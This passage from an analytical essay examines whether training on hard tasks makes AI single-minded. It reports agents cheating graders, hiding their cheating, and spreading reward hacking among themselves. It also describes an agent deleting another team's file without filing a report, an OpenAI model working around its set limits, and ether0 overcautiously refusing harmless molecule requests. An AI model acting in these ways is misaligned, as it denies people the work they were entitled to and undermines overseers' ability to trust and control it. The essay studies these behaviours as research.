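Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, that would be evidence against the view that training on hard problems produces a single-minded agent.

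### Whether scattered answers mean scattered goals

The conclusion depends on treating consistency of results as evidence about goals, but results can vary even when the goal is constant. A model that guesses when it is unsure can give scattered answers while always trying to be right. Consistent errors don't establish that a model has a wrong goal either, since a model that has learned a common misconception will give the same wrong answer every time.

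The measure for software repairs has a further problem, which a little algebra brings out. Suppose a model's code passes a certain unit test with probability p. If passing counts as 1 and failing as 0, the average result is p and the target is 1. Then

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

and the two add up to 1 − p. The incoherence is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which is simply p. For a single test, then, incoherence is just the pass rate. Across many tests, it is an average of pass rates in which the tests that the model fails most often count for more.

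A model that never passes a test therefore has an incoherence of 0. That value should indicate a consistent wrong goal, but the model may just lack the skill. If it gets better at reaching the goal and passes half the time, its incoherence rises to 0.5. This doesn't undermine the finding about longer attempts, since the two halves had similar scores. But incoherence is weak evidence about a model's goals unless one already knows why the model fails.

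Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They believe the goals in their tasks matched what people wanted, with no meaningful flaw for a model to exploit, so their science questions and coding tasks can't show how consistently a model would exploit a bad checker. When the training objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models get better, because a capable model will reliably do what the objective rewards. They therefore see their results as a reason to study reward hacking more.

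### Tasks that take people 27 hours

If models fell apart on long tasks, progress on such tasks should have stalled. The evaluation organisation METR has found the opposite. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. Researchers time people on many tasks, have the model attempt the same ones, and fit a curve such as

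P(success) = σ(k(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, k sets the steepness, and σ is the S-shaped curve described earlier. At t = h, the chance of success is one half. With k = 0.6, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 5.4 hours.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

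METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few very long tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks get hardly any more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

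A model can have both a long horizon and high incoherence, because the horizon depends on how often the model succeeds, while incoherence describes how it fails. If a model succeeds in half of all attempts at a set of 27-hour tasks, its incoherence could be 0, because it always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest, or 0.5, because it has an even chance on every task.

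Long tasks also need not end in confusion if the agent can correct its mistakes. Hägele and colleagues expect random errors to build up unless something corrects them, and in programming an agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it. Self-correction should work less well when the agent gets no clear feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

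Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. If outcome-based training produced a general ability to pursue any goal, we would expect progress to have accelerated as much in work that depends on judgement.

Work inside companies also seems harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates that convert general benchmark scores into METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, those estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This doesn't contradict METR's own measurements, which are separate from the converted estimates, but it is a reason not to take 27 hours to mean that a model could take over any job of that length.

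### How often finished models cheat

None of these measures distinguishes an agent that works hard at a goal from one that will break rules to reach it. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Their formula would give a higher score to an agent that broke a rule to build a taller tower than to one that obeyed the rule.

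The security company Gray Swan measures this side of goal pursuit in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker puts 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
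| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes fooling a grader, but also pursuing an assigned goal while ignoring a limit that any colleague would understand. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared between teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

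An average doesn't show how consistent the cheating is. A rate of 62.8% could mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheats in about 16 of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or that it cheats in roughly five of every eight attempts in each scenario. The first pattern would suggest that particular situations trigger the behaviour, and the second that the model is lax more generally about how it completes tasks.

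### One kind of training, many rates

The highest cheating rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest, and even two Gemini 4 models from November 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. Outcome-based training is therefore very unlikely to produce one fixed disposition to cheat, since that should make the leading developers' models cheat at similar rates.

It is still plausible, though a weaker claim, that this training makes most models somewhat more inclined to cheat and that developers counteract this tendency with varying success. Some evidence points in that direction. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

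The rate also depends heavily on what an agent has just seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six leading models. Vaid told the agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record of their teammates' work was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had earlier seen cheating accepted and 32% among those who had seen only an empty record. The weights didn't change, so a model's cheating rate depends on its circumstances as well as on the model itself.

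Low rates of cheating have several possible explanations. A model may have learned to respect limits, or it may be so good at the tasks that cheating gains it nothing. A model given to metagaming might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The rates themselves are somewhat uncertain, because the people and language models that look for cheating can miss it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes in programming tasks, so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

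Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in their pretraining data, imitation examples, reinforcement learning problems and checkers, and safety training. Developers also publish few of these details. The train-puzzle experiment changed only the checker, so it is much better evidence about causes, even though its model was far smaller.

Later training can even reverse which developer's reinforcement learning appears safer. Suppose one developer's reinforcement learning raises a model's cheating rate from 5% to 50%, and safety training then lowers it to 2%. Another developer's reinforcement learning raises the rate from 5% to 10%, with no safety training afterward. Someone who tested only the finished models would find rates of 2% and 10%, and might conclude that the first developer's reinforcement learning was safer, although it raised the cheating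 rate by 45 percentage points and the second developer's raised it by only 5.

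## Discoveries made by general-purpose agents

Benchmarks can measure how hard a finished model works at a goal, but only on tasks built for testing. In 2026, general-purpose models produced major results in mathematics, and their developers published unusually detailed accounts of some of the runs. These accounts give some idea of which parts of agency the work needed and where they came from. Some parts may have come from outside the model, since a harness can keep track of a plan and a person can insist on another attempt after the model has judged a problem hopeless.

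Three of the runs have detailed public accounts. Anthropic carried out two of them with its model Claude, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the third. The token count for the zeta run includes an earlier, unsuccessful session.

| Run | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | about 60 | a day and a half | 31 million |
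| Formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion |

### The zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. The full hypothesis has since been proved, but the August run still offers the closest view of how an AI system made a discovery.

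Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. In the first session it tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, one copy of Claude launched and coordinated sub-agents, which are separate copies of the model. Each sub-agent saw only a written brief and the files named in it. Between them, they ran 2,400 shell commands and thousands of numerical checks.

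Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from the logs, sorts the 60 launches by outcome. Thirty were attacks on the hypothesis that failed or led nowhere, 13 checked other agents' work, and only two supplied the central ideas.

One of those ideas concerns a quadratic form, an expression such as x² − y². Rewriting such a form never changes how many of its squares are positive or how many are negative. Mathematicians can calculate the relevant form from either the zeros or the primes. Zeros off the critical line come in pairs, and each pair adds one positive and one negative square, while a zero on the line adds only a positive one. The coordinator asked a sub-agent to find an upper limit on the number of off-line zeros by counting negative squares. Within an hour, the sub-agent concluded that there were no negative squares in any range it could compute, so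 counting them gave no information about the zeros.

It then turned to the positive squares. Suppose a stretch contains N zeros, none of them repeated, and n of them lie on the line. The others form (N − n)/2 pairs, so the number of positive squares P satisfies

P ≤ n + (N − n)/2

which rearranges to n ≥ 2P − N. The sub-agent argued from the primes alone that P is at least about 3N/4, so at least half of the zeros lie on the line. The brief had named the goal, a proof that some fixed share of the zeros is on the line, but not this way of reaching it.

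Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) reproduces the sub-agent's record of 54 messages over three and a half hours. The whole argument appears all at once after about 37 minutes with almost no messages. The record leaves out the model's private reasoning, so it isn't enough to establish how the idea arose.

Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3", a target the coordinator had guessed three minutes earlier. By the same formula, this would require P to be 5N/6. One sub-agent improved the choice of test functions, which raised the share from 50% to only 50.66%. Another ran experiments that contradicted its brief, and proved a new inequality by a route the coordinator hadn't recommended. Four minutes after it saved the proof, a technical fault ended its run. The coordinator read the files, checked the five-line proof and restarted the agent with a list of the remaining tasks. The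 new inequality gave two thirds, and the better test functions raised this to 67.2%.

The agents also worked hard to find errors in their own results. The coordinator responded to the one-half claim with "my prior is that it's wrong". It assigned a different part of the argument to each of three sub-agents and told them to find the error without reading one another's reports. One found a false premise and proposed a repair. A later referee gave the two-thirds result only about a 40% chance of holding. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the finished paper, and Claude worked with another employee to formalize the proof in Lean.

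### Who supplied the persistence

In its announcement, Anthropic describes Sumner's part as mostly encouragement, such as "believe in yourself". The paper, which lists Claude as its author, credits him with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. According to the logs, none of the three approaches he suggested early on led to the result, but his short messages changed the course of the work several times.

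At the start of the second session, for example, the coordinator read 106 ideas left over from the first and told Sumner that none was a partial proof and that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder". He pressed it to attack the problem anyway. Later, a sub-agent found the obstruction that became the starting point for the one-half argument. The coordinator did nothing with it for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for more ideas.

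The sub-agents therefore persisted on their own through jobs of a few hours, but the project as a whole relied heavily on Sumner to keep it going. Soares's argument fits the sub-agents well, since the one whose approach turned up nothing went back to the goal with a different approach. The coordinator might have stopped much earlier if a person hadn't pushed it to continue.

Situational awareness seems to have played a part too. Anthropic suggests that Claude's early scepticism may have come from what it had learned in training about the limits of AI models. If so, this knowledge discouraged the model from trying. Situational awareness also seems to have made the coordinator's reports more careful. The coordinator recorded that only other copies of itself had refereed the result and that a human expert needed to check it.

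The agents showed little sign of instrumental behaviour. Some sub-agents launched their own helpers, three to search the literature and one to act as a hostile referee. Launching helpers is a way to get more resources, but the work justified it.

### Keeping track of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, so Claude's task in August 2026 was to formalise the theorem, which means rewriting a known argument so that a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic, the finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

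Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond a one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes encouraged the agents or set priorities, for instance by asking them to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur soon. However, the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects, so much of the mathematical direction came from the literature.

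The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the platform that solved the problem.

The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a graph in which each node is a theorem statement, linked to the statements it depends on. An agent picks an open statement and proves it, assuming the statements it depends on are true. Once agents have proved all of those too, the platform marks the statement as proved. Agents can also search plain-language descriptions of the theorems to find work they can reuse. No agent has to remember the whole project, because the graph records what is left to do.

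This made the individual jobs much smaller. Six billion tokens spread over 29,500 theorems is about 200,000 tokens per theorem, including planning and failed attempts. That is only about 1.5 times the average of 131,000 tokens for a single attempt in one software-repair setup used for training. Lean checks each proof, so many of the jobs resembled those developers give to specialised provers.

Besides filling in proofs, the agents wrote the intermediate statements and reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, which caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued for a case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The agents also revised their plans. One noticed that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem estimated to take months. On the fifth morning,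 the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but the agents finished it that evening.

When a staff member asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised, an agent decided that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Claude chose most of the published excerpts, so they probably show the agents at their best.

Anthropic reports no controlled comparison of the two setups. The agents in the early failed attempts could evidently prove many of the parts, since those attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. But they couldn't keep a project of this size on course. The coordinator in the zeta run managed with ordinary files, but that project used about one two-hundredth as many tokens. It still credited the repair of the false premise to the wrong sub-agent, and the draft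 paper repeated the mistake.

Surge AI's researchers describe two habits that matter here: keeping track of the relevant facts and sticking to the larger requirement. In the Fermat run, software handled part of both. Some waste remained. By Claude's own later assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

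The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, even if the fluid starts at rest and the outside force on it is smooth. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

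OpenAI's staff made many of the strategic decisions. After hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, they set agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. Staff also assigned easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the solution for fluids without viscosity. They later used the programming agent Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to other groups, including the one that went on to find the proof.

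In the zeta run, a copy of Claude had done similar work, deciding which approaches to try and which results to pass along. The harness for Navier–Stokes let agents send messages within their groups, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem and 4.9 million across all the problems they tried. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

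The agents also had a promising method to build on. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already created singularities by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, so the main remaining task was to make the force smooth.

How much direction OpenAI's staff added is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, he alleges that OpenAI turned to outside forces after learning of their work. OpenAI replies that it covered every version of the problem and saw none of the pair's work before they released it. If Buckmaster is right, people gave the agents a valuable hint about where to look. Even the rumour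 was useful, because it suggested that the prize problems were within reach. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to prompt someone to spend millions of dollars finding it first.

The run was so large that it is hard to judge how persistent any one agent was. If 10,000 agents worked independently and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a key idea, there would be a 63% chance that at least one found it, even if each gave up after a single try. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's agents shared their findings. But divided among 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens is about 13 million each, less than half of what the whole zeta project used.

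### A mathematician's direction

The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 depended more on one person's mathematics. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had seen how two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a comparable situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, he says the argument needed a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed its length.

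The result was a Lean proof of 17 million lines. Dozens of people compiled it before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without expert guidance. Sumner asked Claude to prove the same theorem in August without such guidance and didn't get a proof, which is some evidence for this claim. The comparison is imperfect because Claude may have improved in the three months between the two attempts, and because Alpöge's timeline starts with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced only in October. The Riemann Hypothesis, the problem given to Minsky's imaginary machine, was solved by a mathematician and a model dividing the work, not by a single-minded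 agent.

### Where the agency came from

Part of the agency in these runs came from outside the model. Sumner kept the zeta project going, Prove2Me kept the Fermat project organised, and OpenAI's staff decided where to send their agents. The rest must have come from training, but Anthropic and OpenAI give no breakdown that would show which part of the training was responsible.

The agents' skills offer some clues about which training produced them. Single-answer training in mathematics can reward a model for testing a claim on a special case or looking for a counterexample, and the agents often did both. The zeta coordinator told most of its research sub-agents to try their arguments on functions for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail, because an argument that also worked for those functions would have to be wrong. But that kind of training never requires a model to brief a colleague,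 restart a failed run or tell the staff which checks are still outstanding. Those skills more likely came from training on multi-step work, or from pretraining text about how people run research projects.

The software used in both runs is consistent with this explanation. The sub-agents in the zeta run worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the Fermat run's harness was based on the same tool. Anthropic describes the model in the Fermat run as general-purpose. Practice at managing long programming jobs could well have carried over to managing long proofs, much as Surge AI's office training improved software repair. The runs can't confirm this, though, because nobody compared models with different training.

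Formalisation would suit such a comparison because progress is easy to count. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on mathematics problems with single answers, and another on the same problems plus multi-step work outside mathematics. They could then give each copy a new theorem to formalise, with and without a shared graph. If the mathematics-only copy did nearly as well as the other when given the graph, good software could replace much of the agency that models learn. If it still did much worse, the extra training would be providing something the software couldn't.

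None of the accounts describes a model carrying a goal of its own from one job to another. Sumner could change the target with a few words, and the coordinator finished by recommending that a person read its paper next. This is the kind of redirectable competence Christiano had in mind. The accounts are weak evidence that the models had no other goals, because the companies wanted to present their models well and didn't set out to test whether they sought resources they didn't need.

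It is also unclear how far the ability extends. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. All these projects relied heavily on checking, and wedding planning has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to reject each bad step.

### Persistence and the unit distance model

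An earlier discovery is more directly relevant to the risks of persistence. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model as general-purpose and designed to work autonomously for very long periods. It credits the disproof to the model without describing what staff or the harness contributed.

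OpenAI later paused internal use of the model because it had acted outside its set limits in situations where earlier models had given up.

OpenAI traces both the usefulness and the risk to persistence. A model needs persistence to make progress on a hard conjecture, but the same trait can lead it to work around a restriction. This somewhat supports Soares's claim that a system good at overcoming obstacles may treat a limit as another obstacle.

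It's unclear whether training on mathematics caused the behaviour, because OpenAI built this model for long tasks of many kinds, and training for long autonomous work could produce persistence without any mathematics. Comparing the model with earlier ones doesn't help, because they probably differed in several other ways too. To isolate the effect of mathematics, OpenAI would need to train a copy of the model on the same long tasks but without the mathematics problems, then test both copies under the same limits.

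Forgetting may also explain some of the unwanted actions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests developers can reduce the unwanted behaviour without making the model less persistent. OpenAI has since restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. But it had also added stronger monitoring, so this result can't be attributed to the training alone.

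## Discoveries made by specialised systems

OpenAI's unit distance model was skilled at mathematics and so persistent that its developers had to restrain it. Other AI systems have matched or beaten experts in one field but cannot do anything outside it. Their inputs and outputs belong to a single domain, such as protein sequences, weather maps or formal proofs.

### Prediction without action

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It also uses related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. In 2020 its second version came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins.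 Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

AlphaFold learned by supervised training, without any reinforcement learning. The network predicted protein structures that experimenters had already measured, and the training software adjusted the weights to reduce the error.

GraphCast, a weather model from the same company, also learned without reinforcement learning. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) describes how the operational version learned first from a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2017, and then from more recent records of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, each starting from the previous prediction. GraphCast has no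 actions to choose between, though this process looks a little like planning.

Machine-learned weather models are now used in routine forecasting. ECMWF has run its own since February 2025, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that a version producing 51 alternative forecasts followed in July 2025. GraphCast consistently beat ECMWF's main single-forecast physics model on many measures, according to *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026).

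AI weather models are weaker on rare events. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites research in which physics-based models did better on record-breaking extremes, which by definition lie outside the training data. The training objective can add to the problem. If a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 20 or 40 metres per second, the single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 30, which won't happen. Producing many alternative forecasts helps. Some forecasters combine the two approaches. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI, physics-based and hybrid models, cites work that steers the large-scale patterns of a physics model towards an AI forecast.

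AlphaFold and GraphCast show that a system can reach expert level in a hard field without pursuing any goal. Protein structure had looked hard for decades, so these systems fit Drexler's view better than that of Yudkowsky and Soares. But in AlphaFold's case, people supplied the persistence that Soares considers necessary. Biologists spent decades measuring the structures it learned from, and its developers had to redesign the system after a weaker first version.

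### How AlphaProof looks for a proof

AlphaProof is the clearest case of reinforcement learning on a narrow scientific task. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how this Google DeepMind system finds proofs in Lean. At each step, the system receives the proof state (the assumptions and remaining goals) and chooses a tactic, a short command that might split a goal into cases or simplify an equation. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or a new proof state. The attempt ends when no goals are left or the computing budget runs out.

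AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, only the longest part counts. If a goal splits into two parts that need one and seven further tactics, the score from that point is −7. If they need four each, the score is −4, although the total is eight in both cases. The reward therefore favours dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

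A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program uses both outputs to explore a tree of possible proofs. Leaving out one tuning setting, it picks the tactic a in state s with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a|s) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)

Q is higher when the proof seems closer to completion, π is the probability the network gave the tactic, N(s) is how many times the search has tried any tactic in this state, N(s, a) is how many times it has tried this one, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 tries in this state. The tactic to which the network gave the highest probability has a probability of 0.6, 15 tries and a Q of 0.39, so it scores 0.39 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.54. Another tactic has a probability of 0.3, one try and a Q of 0.30, so it scores 0.30 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 0.90. The search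 tries the second tactic next because it has explored that tactic so little. When a goal has split into parts, the formula changes to favour the part that looks hardest, since the proof fails if any part does.

### How AlphaProof learns

After pretraining on code and mathematical text, the network was trained to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. For the reinforcement learning, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but the network could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them.

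A program called the matchmaker assigns these statements to AlphaProof and randomly selects whether each should be proved or disproved. It prioritises new problems and those AlphaProof solves only some of the time. The network then learns to imitate the proofs and disproofs its search has found, while failed attempts leave its weights unchanged.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of these, starting with simpler, more general or otherwise related versions and then varying the most promising ones. A copy of the network trains on them with the same reinforcement learning and keeps attempting the original problem. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips and 43.7% with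 12 hours. Training on variants, which took an average of 500 chip-days per problem, raised this to 58.3%.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after two to three days of training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they reached a silver-medal score. People translated the problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

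### A planner in a closed world

AlphaProof plans intensively, comparing many sequences of actions before choosing one, but the other three parts of agency have almost no way to appear. Its only input is proof states, which don't indicate whether it is in training, testing or use. Its target changes with every problem, and half the time the task is to refute the statement instead of proving it.

During training, the matchmaker raises the computing budget for a problem after each failure, so a system that sought computing time could get more by failing on purpose. But the network doesn't see its budget, and failed attempts don't change its weights, so training can't reinforce deliberate failure.

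A copy trained on variants of one theorem is the closest system yet to Minsky's machine, because it spends days on a single mathematical goal and does better with more computing power. It can only propose proof tactics, so it can't take over other computers.

AlphaProof's version of Lean contains a special axiom that temporarily closes goals while the software checks a step. A proof that used this axiom directly would be worthless, so the developers restricted access to it, and a final check confirms that each proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

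AlphaProof shows that reinforcement learning can produce strong planning without any visible agency outside the task, but it can't show whether the same training would change a system able to act more widely. A language model trained on narrow scientific problems is a better test of that, because it can still write about anything.

### A language model trained on chemistry

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, trained such a model, ether0, in 2025. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes how FutureHouse started with a general assistant with 24 billion parameters and trained it on 640,730 problems, such as changing a molecule to make it more soluble. The answer to each problem is a molecule or a reaction.

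The model first learned to imitate about 14,000 shortened reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Seven copies then each learned a different group of tasks through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. A single model then learned to imitate the copies' correct answers, and finally trained on all the tasks together with GRPO.

After seeing 46,000 training examples, ether0 predicted the products of reactions with 70% accuracy. The Molecular Transformer, an earlier system built only for this task, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions. ether0 also beat the leading general models of the time on every type of open-answer problem, but on multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1% against 52.2% for OpenAI's o1. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) later compared ether0 with DeepSeek-R1 on 75 multiple-choice problems from the ether0 developers' dataset. ether0 solved 25 and DeepSeek-R1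 solved 24.

Narayanan and colleagues also counted how often habits such as checking and backtracking appeared during training. These became more common on tasks like finding a molecule with a given formula, where written reasoning helped a lot. They hardly changed on solubility edits, where reasoning had no clear benefit. This is what we would expect from the covariance argument, and it suggests that even within chemistry, training makes a habit more common mainly on tasks where it helps.

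With earlier versions of the checker, the model earned reward for some unwanted molecules. It added peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, to reach the required oxygen count, and hydrazines to increase solubility. The developers then rejected any molecule with a ring or local group of atoms that didn't appear in their collection of known molecules.

ether0's developers report that intensive reinforcement learning removed the model's general ability to follow instructions, chat and hold a conversation over several turns. However, they didn't separate the effect of reinforcement from that of the two rounds of imitation. Their explanation may be wrong, because Huan and colleagues saw imitation damage instruction following while reinforcement left it intact.

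Other groups tested ether0 on unfamiliar chemistry. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), Hassen, Bernatavicius and colleagues asked models where a molecule could be taken apart, as a first step in working out how to make it. This was similar to one of ether0's training tasks, for which it had seen 67,252 problems, but the answer had to be in a different form. ether0 produced no valid predictions, while large general models did best. ether0 also did poorly on almost all the polymer tasks in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026).

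Refusal did spread too widely in ether0. According to *MolRGen* (2026), the model refused about 11% of attempts to generate harmless molecules, and refused at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts, citing the risk of making dangerous substances. *MolRGen* attributes the refusals to overly cautious safety training, so they probably have little to do with the chemistry rewards.

These tests show that narrow training can make a language model less general, at least when developers train it hard on one subject and include nothing to preserve its other skills. A model that can no longer hold a conversation is unlikely to be a general agent. None of the tests measured situational awareness, resource seeking or lasting goals.

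### The same problems, two kinds of system

Researchers have tested specialised and general systems on the same mathematics problems, and the most direct comparison comes from AlphaProof's developer. For *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) built AlphaProof Nexus, in which the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a draft proof, Lean reports the errors, and Gemini tries again. If a round ends with gaps in the proof, Gemini writes down lessons from that round for the next one.

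In the full version, Gemini can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps, and several copies of Gemini share drafts, which another model ranks. This version solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

In one attempt, Gemini, the general model, outlined a proof, and AlphaProof, the specialised one, proved all but one of the statements in it. Gemini classed the remaining statement as too large and split it into smaller lemmas, which AlphaProof then proved.

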